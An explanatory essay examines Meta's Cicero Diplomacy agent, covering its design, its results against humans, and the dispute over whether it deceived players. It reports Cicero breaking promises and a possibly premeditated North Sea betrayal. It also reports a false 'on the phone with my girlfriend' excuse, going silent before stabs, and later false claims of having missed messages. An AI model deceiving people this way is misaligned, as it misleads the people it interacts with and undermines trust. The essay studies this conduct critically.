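# Meta's Cicero in Diplomacy: what it showed, and whether it deceived

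## The game of Diplomacy and how Cicero was built to play it

Cicero is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before every move. FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, presented it in November 2022. It combines a language model that writes messages to the other players with a planning algorithm that picks the moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced it in the *Science* paper *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked with. Peter Park and co-authors later read its game transcripts and concluded that it had engaged in premeditated deception. Much of that disagreement is about what the program computed before and after it sent a message.

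### The game

The board is a map of Europe in 1901. Each player runs one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey) and starts with three or four units, which are armies or fleets. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centers, marked territories that count as points and also determine how many units a power can keep. Whoever holds 18 of them, a majority, wins outright and takes the entire score. That seldom happens. Cicero's league games otherwise stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and the players split the score by the squares of their center counts:

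$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centers that player $i$ holds. Twelve centers thus earn four times as much as six. The seven scores always add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 0.143.

On each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs. Each player then writes one order for each unit, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. In most fights, the side with more support takes the region, and a tie usually leaves every unit where it was. A unit can also support another player's unit, so much of the talk is about who will support whom. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) point out in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a power on its own often cannot advance against a neighbor.

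A support order works only if it names the move the other unit actually makes. An English fleet that supports a German army into Belgium contributes nothing if the army goes to Holland. Allies therefore have to agree on details, but no rule enforces the agreement, and each must write orders before seeing whether the other kept it. A "stab" is an attack on a player who believed the attacker was an ally. A stab can gain a player a lot, but the surviving players negotiate again next turn, and a player whom nobody believes gets no support. A member of the Cicero team, answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, said this is why the best players very rarely lie.

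### Why self-play was not enough

The strongest chess and Go programs learned by playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play with enough computing power is guaranteed to converge to a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent.

The guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate. There may be countless workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since a program that learned to communicate only by playing copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

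This problem arises even when players cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play alone to train a program named DORA on the "no-press" variant, in which players only submit orders. DORA decisively beat top human players in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, less than the 14.3% that an equal player would get. One SearchBot against six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was a capable player, but it had learned conventions that worked among its own copies and that outsiders did not share. Even a second DORA, trained from a different random seed, did not share them, and each version scored only about 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

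A model that only predicts what a human would do in its position has a different flaw. It learns which messages go with which moves but not why, and other players can exploit that. Brown and colleagues give an example from their own imitation model. Playing England, it put about 94% probability on sending an army to Norway, a natural follow-up to its opening. Then Russia wrote "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had not agreed to this, and the model put 85% on Belgium. In human games, people tend to write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as a sign of one.

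The solution was to let the program plan but penalize it for departing from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm, called piKL. Bakhtin and colleagues later entered two programs that had learned by self-play, DORA and Diplodocus-High, in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Only Diplodocus-High was trained with the penalty. Across 50 games each, DORA's average score was 13% and Diplodocus-High's was 27%, with standard errors of three and four points. Cicero adds dialogue to this approach.

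### One turn of Cicero

The training data consisted of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, an online Diplomacy site. Of these, 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in all. The team took a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message from the conversation so far, the board, the recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, Cicero always set the rating to the top bracket, roughly the best fifth of players, so that it would imitate stronger players.

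The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. In that time Cicero ran through a loop:

1. An imitation model reads the board and the conversations and estimates what each player would probably do. Its estimates are the anchor policies. For each player Cicero keeps 35 plausible sets of orders.
2. piKL shifts these estimates toward moves that would score well for the player in question. Cicero then picks the one set of orders for itself that does best against the predicted play of the others.
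3. For the player it is about to write to, Cicero forms an intent, a set of planned moves for itself and for that player. Its own half is the move it has just picked. For the other half it looks at the moves the partner is reasonably likely to make, and takes the one that helps Cicero most.
4. The dialogue model writes candidate messages on the basis of the intent. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the partner's support, the message may be a request for that support.
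5. Filters discard bad candidates. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense (they rejected about 53% of messages in the league), and further checks look for contradictions with the intent, strategic blunders, rude language and repetition.
6. After every message sent or received, Cicero goes back to the beginning and computes a new intent.
7. When time runs out, it plays the move in its latest intent.

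The planner, not the dialogue model, chooses Cicero's moves. Another team member explained through MetaAI_Official that even the good advice Cicero gave other players came from the planner.

Another player's reply can change Cicero's plan, as Bakhtin and colleagues show with an example in the *Science* paper. Cicero, as France, has just offered England a truce. If England agrees on condition that the French fleet withdraws, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw, so it pulls its own fleet back. If England answers that it cannot trust France, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England accepts but also wants France to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies at the coast, because withdrawing them would leave it too exposed.

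Brown and colleagues list in the supplement some shortcuts taken to speed up this loop. Cicero reused a stored intent for several outgoing messages as long as nothing new had come in. A separate machine handled the conversation with each of the six other players, and only a message from that player interrupted it. Cicero could therefore send one player a message that didn't account for what the others had just said.

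### How piKL weighs a promise

piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own. Player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, which gives a probability to each possible set of orders, and an anchor policy $\tau_i$, which says what a human in that seat would probably do given the board and the conversation. The algorithm assumes that each player maximizes

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

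Here $u_i$ is the player's expected value (a forecast of the final score) when the others play $\pi_{-i}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \| \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$, is zero when the policy equals the anchor and grows as the policy favors moves a human would rarely make. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from the anchor.

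The algorithm approaches a solution by repetition. In round $t$ it computes the value $Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)$ of every candidate action against the others' current policies, and then updates:

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \pi^{t} = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

The left-hand formula multiplies the human probability of an action by a factor that rises with the action's value. The right-hand formula averages the result into the running estimate. An advantage of $\lambda$ in value multiplies the odds of an action by $e$, about 2.7.

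When Cicero predicts other players' moves, it draws $\lambda$ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 (before an adjustment for how volatile the position is), because some players stick closely to what they said and others pursue points. If a move is worth 0.01 more than its rival, its odds rise by about 3% at $\lambda = 0.3$ and about 22,000-fold at $\lambda = 0.001$. Cicero doesn't check incoming messages for lies, so these predictions are its only defense against liars. They move away from what a player promised if breaking the promise would benefit that player.

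For its own orders Cicero uses a simpler rule. It picks the action

$$a_i^{*} = \arg\max_{a_i}\; \big[\,u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i)\,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Promises affect this formula only through the anchor policy $\tau_i$. A human who has just promised a move will probably make it, so $\tau_i$ gives that move a high probability.

An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the anchor gives the promised move a probability of 0.9 and a stab 0.1. The promised move then has a head start of $0.003 \times (\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1) = 0.003 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.0066$, so Cicero stabs only if that would raise its expected value by more than about 0.0066. A whole game is worth 1 and the average share is 0.143, so the head start is less than a twentieth of an average share. Even with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.0138, because the logarithm grows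 slowly.

So a promise works mostly as a tie-breaker, by design. Brown and colleagues write that the small $\lambda$ made the agent prefer actions consistent with the dialogue when several had similar predicted values. They multiplied all $\lambda$ values by ten on the first turn, but did so to get more varied, human-like openings.

What $u_i$ leaves out may matter more than the size of $\lambda$. The value model takes in the board and the recent orders but not the messages, so its inputs can show an attack on a neighbor but not that the attack broke a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships over the course of a game. Cicero therefore accounted for the loss of trust that restrains a human player from stabbing only as far as it showed in the pieces on the board.

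### What "honest" meant in the design

Promises had little influence on Cicero's choice of moves, so its honesty had to come from matching its messages to its planned moves. When the dialogue model writes a message, it receives the orders Cicero currently intends to play as input, and it has learned to write messages that match them. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, wrote through the MetaAI_Official account that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take."

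Teaching the model to match its input took some care, because the training games record messages and final orders but not intentions. Final orders make poor labels for intentions because the sender may have lied, or may have changed plans after a later message. A dialogue model trained on such labels could learn to write "I'll support you" when the input shows an attack. The team therefore trained a separate model to infer orders from conversations, using only a "truthful" subset of the data. To find that subset, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labeling a message, they also hid everything that came after it and added an invented line from each side confirming the orders.

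The inferred orders included the ones under discussion in 97% of 194 messages that the researchers had labeled by hand, compared with 77% for the most basic version. Using the truthful subset accounted for the last four percentage points. The team then labeled every message in the data this way, including lies, so that a lie would ideally be labeled with the orders the liar professed rather than the ones the liar then played.

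The method mostly worked. Two expert players, both on the research team, judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations they had selected as interesting. They found 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model that was given the board but no intents.

Still, this honesty covers only the current turn. An intent also lists moves for later turns, but to save time a human-imitation model fills those in, and the planner does not examine them. When Cicero tells Italy what it will do next year, the message reflects what a person in its position might say. By next year the promise may have no effect on Cicero's moves, because the models receive only a fixed window of text, typically a few turns of dialogue. Once a promise falls outside that window, it no longer influences the anchor policy.

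The intent also covers only moves, so it does not control the reasons Cicero gives or the feelings it claims to have. The model tended to invent details about its personal life and earlier games, and the team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to curb this.

Cicero's messages match its plan at the time it writes them, but the plan can change afterward, and this matters most for the later dispute. Cicero may promise a move, receive a message from a third player, recompute its plan and play something else. The result is a broken commitment, meaning a move that was promised in a message but is missing from the sender's final orders. The team did not count this as lying. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked with them, wrote in the same Reddit session that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.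 However, nothing in the loop made Cicero tell the other player about the change.

### The two filters that bear on honesty

The dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the intent it had received, and the intent check was meant to catch them. For each candidate message, a model estimated the probability of Cicero's planned move given the conversation, with and without the message. If the message lowered that probability by more than 0.005, Cicero did not send it.

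Brown and colleagues calibrated the check on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version had played against people. Annotators had found a mismatch between message and intent in 20 of them. The check caught 13 of these (65%) but removed 24% of the other messages, so only about one blocked message in twenty was a real mismatch. Mismatches fell from 2.0% of all messages to about 0.9% of those that got through. Twenty cases are too few to estimate these rates precisely. In the league, the check blocked 18.78% of generated messages. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed games between copies of Cicero thought most of what it removed was vague or poor dialogue with no clear contradiction.

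The value filter is meant to keep honesty from hurting Cicero's play. A program that always writes from its real plan may tell its victim where it will attack. The dialogue model also had few examples of messages based on hostile plans, since people rarely announce such plans truthfully. So Cicero samples eight messages, predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one, and computes the expected value of its own planned move against that play. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it drops the bottom three and chooses at random among the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference favored the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time.

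The value filter ranks messages by how well Cicero's planned move would turn out after each one is sent, assuming the recipient does not know the move. It does not test whether the messages are true. When the move is an attack, the filter will tend to drop messages that would lead the victim to defend. Noam Brown acknowledged on Reddit that if Cicero chose to attack a player, it might strategically withhold details of its plans from that player.

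## What games against people showed: winning, talking and keeping promises

### The 2022 league

Cicero's first full test against people was a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where five-minute negotiation turns kept games under two hours. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. An even share of the score is 14.3%, and Bakhtin and colleagues report a mean of 25.8% for Cicero and 12.4% for its opponents.

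Cicero's rank depends on how many games a player must have played to count. By average score it came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. It was fourth among the 46 who played more than one game (the "top 10%" in the paper's abstract) and second among the 19 who played five or more. The one player ahead of it in that last group averaged 35% over 11 games, according to the full list of scores in Brown and colleagues' supplement. Cicero also came first in the league's eight-game tournament, which ranked its 21 participants by the average of their best three games.

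On Reddit, MetaAI_Official described the league's players as a mix of new players and experienced ones with good tournament results. An opponent who had beaten Cicero twice and lost to it once wrote in the same thread that none of the game's top players seemed to have taken part. So the league shows that Cicero was much better than a typical online player, but is weaker evidence of how it compares with the best.

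Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiation periods to be harder for a program, because players then discuss their plans in more detail. They also suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Trust also mattered less in these games than it does among people who play each other for years. Players could not see usernames during a game, so they could not easily recognize someone known for lying in earlier games. Every game also stopped after 1908, so betraying an ally in the last turns had few consequences.

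### What the players were not told

WebDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but nobody told the 82 opponents that their games included one. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected people who knew about it to treat it differently. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to spot the program in order to attack it.

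After the experiments, the team informed everyone who had played, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and told them how to contact the researchers. No message sent during the games suggested that a player thought Cicero was a program. In a chat after one game, a player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts, but this did not lead the others to identify Cicero as a program.

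However one interprets Cicero's promises, the researchers deliberately left the players with a false belief for eight weeks. Brown and colleagues themselves mention mandatory disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one protection against manipulative uses of this kind of technology.

### The independent test

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games and told the players beforehand that a program would take part. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Turns lasted ten minutes. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, of which Cicero wrote 20,270. People labeled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral,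 and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which of their opponents were programs.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so if all players had been equally strong, it would have been expected to win about 14 games and would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and narrowest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

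Players' guesses about which opponents were programs had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines precision (the share of accusations that were right) with recall (the share of programs found), and 1 is perfect. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist. The score does not establish this, because roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, and a player who accused all six would also have scored about 0.8. In a survey after the games, players agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" in only 29% of their answers.

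### Talk or tactics

A program can win at Diplomacy because it negotiates well or because it picks good moves. To separate the two, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games with only Cicero copies. In each game three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three talkers used one of these levels of communication, with 60 games for each:

- **Natural language:** Cicero's ordinary messages.
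- **Moves only:** only the content about game actions got through.
- **Random:** each message was a random one from an old human game, matched for sender, recipient and year.

The researchers then estimated how many supply centers each level added compared with random messages. The best level, moves only, added 0.2 centers, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6). They take this as evidence that Cicero wins by tactics.

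That conclusion is probably mostly right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. An average player holds just under five centers, and the interval is consistent with a benefit of almost a fifth of that. The opponents were also all Ciceros, whose planner gives limited weight to what others write, so good talk might help more against people.

Meta's own simulations show how much the result depends on who receives the messages. Brown and colleagues ran games with one program against six copies of another. Against six Ciceros, a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored all incoming ones scored 10.5%, about a quarter less than the even share of 14.3%. A Cicero made to send roughly four times as many messages scored only 15.7%.

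Against six programs that imitated human players, the ordinary Cicero scored 32.0%. Its score fell to 13.7% when it could not send messages and rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many. The content of the messages hardly mattered, and the imitators helped whoever sent them the most, because friendly messages and friendly moves go together in human games. Brown and colleagues warn that games like these are a poor way to evaluate dialogue.

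The league offers more direct evidence that talking improved Cicero's coordination with other players. At the start of each turn, before any conversation, the team recorded the orders Cicero would have given, and compared them with its final orders. They counted the cases in which one player supported another's move and the other made that move. Cicero would have been involved in 2.1 such cases per game with its pre-conversation orders. With its final orders it was involved in 2.6, about a quarter more, while the human players averaged 3.5.

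Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), his university's account of the study. He called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and said it did not reflect what the program was doing. His criticism goes further than the study's data. Cicero was seldom caught breaking a promise about a move, and the league shows that its conversations helped it coordinate.

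No one has yet tested a silent Cicero in games where people talk to each other as usual. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a similar experiment of five to ten games against people, with Cicero's messages limited to information about moves. Until someone runs such games, the most likely explanation is that Cicero's success came mostly from strong tactics and that conversation helped by an unknown amount.

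### Counting broken promises

To compare promises with moves, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser to find the promises by translating messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. The parser turns "I will support you in Sweden" into a support order by a particular unit. An agreement also counts as a promise, so if England proposes that Germany move to Sweden and Germany says yes, Germany has promised the move.

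Suppose player $i$ writes to player $j$ about a move $a$. Let $F$ be the orders a player finally submits and $I$ the orders the player had planned before the conversation. The two measures are then

$$\text{broken commitment: } a \notin F_i \qquad\qquad \text{persuasion: } a \in F_j \ \text{ and } \ a \notin I_j$$

In the first case, $a$ is a move that $i$ promised to make. In the second, it is a move that $i$ suggested to $j$. People entered their planned orders before each negotiation period, and the researchers logged Cicero's intents.

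In the results table, the percentages for persuasion are shares of attempts, and the other percentages are shares of the messages sent to that kind of recipient.

| Sender → recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion succeeded | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero → human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% | 1,005 (14.4%) | – |
| Human → human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) |
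| Human → Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% | – | 273 (5.3%) |
| Cicero → Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% | – | – |

By this count, Cicero broke its word to people half as often as people broke theirs to each other, and it was about half as persuasive. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are "more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero."

The persuasion result is the more reliable of the two, since its detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, but part of the gap may come from Cicero's design. Cicero proposes moves that its partner is already fairly likely to make, and a suggestion that matches the partner's original plan cannot count as successful persuasion. The players also knew that a program was in the game, which may have made them less willing to follow its advice.

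The detector for broken commitments is much less accurate. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 real cases. The detector caught 20 of them (a recall of 0.71) and raised 19 false alarms (a precision of 0.51). Some false alarms were parsing errors, as when Italy agreed to a retreat "if Serbia gets dislodged" and the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia. If such errors are equally common for Cicero and for people, correcting for them would lower all the rates by the same proportion, and Cicero would still do better than people. But the check combined messages from Cicero and people, so it doesn't show whether the errors are equally common for both.

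Counting broken commitments per message also makes Cicero look better, because it sends so many messages. The 24 games contained roughly 270 pairings of a Cicero with a person, and Cicero sent each person about 26 messages on average. There were roughly 140 cases of one person writing to another, with about 16 messages each. Over a whole game, Cicero therefore broke about one commitment for every five people it dealt with, and people broke about one for every four. That difference could easily be chance, because the counts are small, with 53 detected cases for Cicero and 35 for people. It would be best to divide by the number of promises each side made, but the study does not report that number.

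### Why people suspected Cicero more

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. In the survey, people agreed in 45% of their answers that human players communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players did.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because the players were bad at spotting lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had admitted lying in only five. They missed the other 40 admitted lies. Experts who reviewed a sample of messages from both people and Cicero agreed with the recipient's suspicion in 5 of 289 cases. Cicero's vague or contradictory messages may have looked dishonest, and some players may have distrusted anything they took for a program.

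People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts of lies by all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the gap because most of those messages went to Cicero. The rates are 5.3% and 2.0% when each count is divided by the messages that kind of recipient received. The ratio is still large, but it drops from about six to less than three. The researchers think people lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it would not hold a grudge. The result supports Meta's prediction that players who knew about the program would treat it differently, and it means that neither set of games can substitute for the other.

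### From broken promises to deception

Among people, broken commitments and lies rarely coincided. In one sample of 1,611 messages from human players, the senders had marked 75 as lies. Experts who compared the messages with the players' moves judged only 3 of those 75 deceptive, along with 13 others that the senders had marked as truthful or neutral. In one of those 13, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and marked the message as truthful, then moved there. France may have changed its mind after writing, which is also how Cicero's designers explain its broken promises. The detector treats such a change of plan the same as a promise the sender never meant to keep.

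The detector also misses most of what people lie about. In one game Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human Italy, who replied, "Of course! As long as you don't build too many fleets." The reply was deceptive, but it named no move that the detector could check. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 lies that players had admitted in an earlier set of twelve human games. Only 286, about a third, concerned moves. The rest included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information.

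The same paper tests a better detector, which uses Cicero's own value model. For each proposal, it estimates how much the recipient would gain if the sender kept the bargain, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain if the recipient went along. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message. On 1,000 messages containing 80 admitted lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal about moves that it could evaluate.

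The rates therefore give no sign that Cicero broke explicit promises about the current turn more often than people did, and it may have broken them less often. They do not show whether Cicero planned to break any of the promises it broke. Finding that out would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time it sent the message, and this measure uses only the final orders.

The rates also omit deception by silence, which the value filter makes more likely. If Cicero attacked a neighbor after a friendly conversation without having promised any particular move, the attack would not count as a broken commitment.

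## The transcripts and the charge of premeditated deception

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues made Cicero a leading example of an AI system that had learned to deceive people. They argued that Meta had called Cicero honest but its game transcripts proved otherwise. Peter Park told Courthouse News that it seemed "very suspicious" for a program to do so well at Diplomacy while being largely honest.

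### What Meta had claimed

In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In the next paragraph, they acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Meta's publicity was less careful. On the project page, Meta described the plans behind Cicero's conversations as often "mutually beneficial" for it and the other player. On another page, Meta presented Cicero's "use of honesty" as part of its strength as a player. Mike Lewis, one of the paper's four corresponding authors, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take."

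In their main text, Park and colleagues quote only the words "never intentionally backstab" and take them to mean that Cicero would not attack its allies. The full post, which is in their reference list, makes a narrower claim about what Cicero plans at the time it writes a message. Even that claim was too strong, because by the *Science* paper's own account some messages did not match the plan. And a reader who knew "backstab" only as players use it would probably not have guessed that Cicero could promise peace, compute a new plan and attack without "intentionally" backstabbing anyone.

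### A definition without beliefs or desires

A traditional definition of lying is saying something you believe is false to get the listener to believe it. Applying this to a program requires deciding whether programs have beliefs and intentions, which philosophers dispute. Park and colleagues avoid the question by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs must arise regularly, not by accident, and must arise because the system is optimizing for another goal, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. They argue that for managing risk, it matters only whether the behavior would count as deceptive in a human.

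In an appendix, they add that AI systems may have beliefs and goals after all. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of. If attributing goals to a system is the best way to predict what it does, that is some evidence that it has goals. They also respond to the view that language models only play roles, arguing that a model can learn to play a deceptive role.

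Cicero clearly pursued an outcome other than the truth, as the definition requires. Noam Brown wrote from the MetaAI_Official account that it "always tries to maximize its own score." It is unclear whether Cicero systematically caused false beliefs.

Park and colleagues also say more about Cicero than the definition supports. They call it "an expert liar" that engaged in premeditated deception and made a commitment "it never intended to keep." Those phrases attribute intention, which the definition leaves out. With most language models there would be no clear way to check such claims, but each of Cicero's messages about moves had an explicit plan behind it, in the form of a list of orders. Whether a promise contradicted that plan is a factual question that can be answered without a theory of machine minds.

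### The North Sea

The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against people. Park and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea, the region off England's east coast.
2. Cicero told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Once this had convinced England, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

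The Cicero team usually explained a broken promise as a change of plan. One member, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero did not always follow through because "it may change its mind about what moves to make," but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues answer that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England.

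Their answer rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero made England an honest promise and then got a better offer from Germany. But Cicero recomputed its intent after every message, so its plan could have shifted from attack to defense while it talked with England and back again when it talked with Germany. Its conversations also ran on separate machines that could reuse a stored intent, so Cicero may have based its messages to England on a plan that its talk with Germany had already made obsolete.

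The promise was also conditional. Cicero said what it would do if someone else attacked, but an intent is a list of orders and cannot express an "if." If the attack was meant for a later turn, the planner had not examined it, because an imitation model filled in the moves for later turns. The promise might then be only what a person playing France would typically have written.

Or the message may have slipped past the intent check. At the error rate Meta found in a small test of that check, about 50 of Cicero's league messages would have contradicted its plan, slightly more than one per game. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that ordinary errors could produce several cases like this one.

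That explanation does not fully answer the charge, because the value filter favors messages that leave the target of a planned attack unprepared. A false reassurance that got past the intent check would therefore have a better chance of reaching England than an honest warning. Brown and colleagues write that the value filter is there to "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent." The dialogue model's errors may be random, but the filter can skew the ones that reach other players in Cicero's favor, which comes close to what Park and colleagues mean by systematic.

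Choosing between these explanations requires knowing Cicero's intent when it wrote to England. If it was planning to attack the North Sea, the charge of premeditation holds, at least in the sense that Cicero promised one thing while planning another. If it was planning to stay out or to help England, it changed its plan later and didn't tell England. Its final orders would show whether it attacked, but not what it was planning when it made the promise. Park and colleagues argue from the sequence of messages alone.

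Meta's public release probably doesn't settle the matter. According to the README in ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of Meta's code repository, the release contains game records and the conversations of players who agreed to publication. Neither the README nor the description of the separate data file that Bakhtin and colleagues deposited for the paper's figures and tables mentions logged intents. But Meta also released the trained models, so researchers could run Cicero again from the same point in a recorded conversation and see which plans it tends to form. Because the planning involves random sampling, this would show how probable an intent was, not which intent Cicero actually had during the game.

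### The other cases

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides keep their units out of, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. A change of plan easily explains this, and Park and colleagues classify it as betrayal, not premeditated deception. In their view, an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept, but Meta's design aimed only at the first condition.

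They also say that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances no longer helped it win. A couple of transcripts aren't enough to establish that, but Cicero's rule for choosing moves nearly is, because under that rule a modest expected gain could outweigh almost any promise.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to attack each other. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues present this as Cicero explaining its deception. The reply is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked, since Bakhtin and colleagues list "providing explanations for its actions" among the things their intents could not properly control. The planner did forecast Russia's moves, so the explanation may have been accurate, but the dialogue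 model could have written it even if it was not, and many human players would have said the same.

The last case is a plain falsehood. Meta's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked Cicero where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of the corresponding authors, posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke. A change of plan can't explain the message, and the intent check couldn't have caught it, because it had nothing to do with moves. Cicero was most likely imitating people, who do give such excuses when they play online.

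Park and colleagues suggest in their main text that the lie "may have helped" Cicero by making it seem human. In the appendix, they state that Cicero's goal was to win by building trust. Nothing in the exchange supports this stronger claim. Their definition of deception doesn't require such a goal, because they count imitating text as an outcome other than the truth. But the definition does require a regular pattern, and this was a single excuse after an outage.

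### Silence and excuses

Better evidence of a pattern came from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player and a co-author of the *Science* paper. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects researchers' accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems.

Zijlstra begins with a point in Meta's favor, that Cicero "generally would not lie about what it was doing." But when Cicero planned to stab a player, or to make some other move the player would resent, it stopped writing to them. The dialogue model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero also sometimes went silent when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something less useful to it.

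This doesn't quite fit the published description of the value filter, which drops three of eight candidate messages and so could not have rejected all of them on its own. The other filters may have removed the rest, or the separate module that decided when and to whom to write may have contributed. Zijlstra may also have been simplifying the combined effect.

If Cicero was still working with the player, it would quite often open the next turn by apologizing that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from the training games, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse "worked surprisingly well," provided Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player. The player would often accept that there had been a misunderstanding and keep cooperating, which left Cicero much better off.

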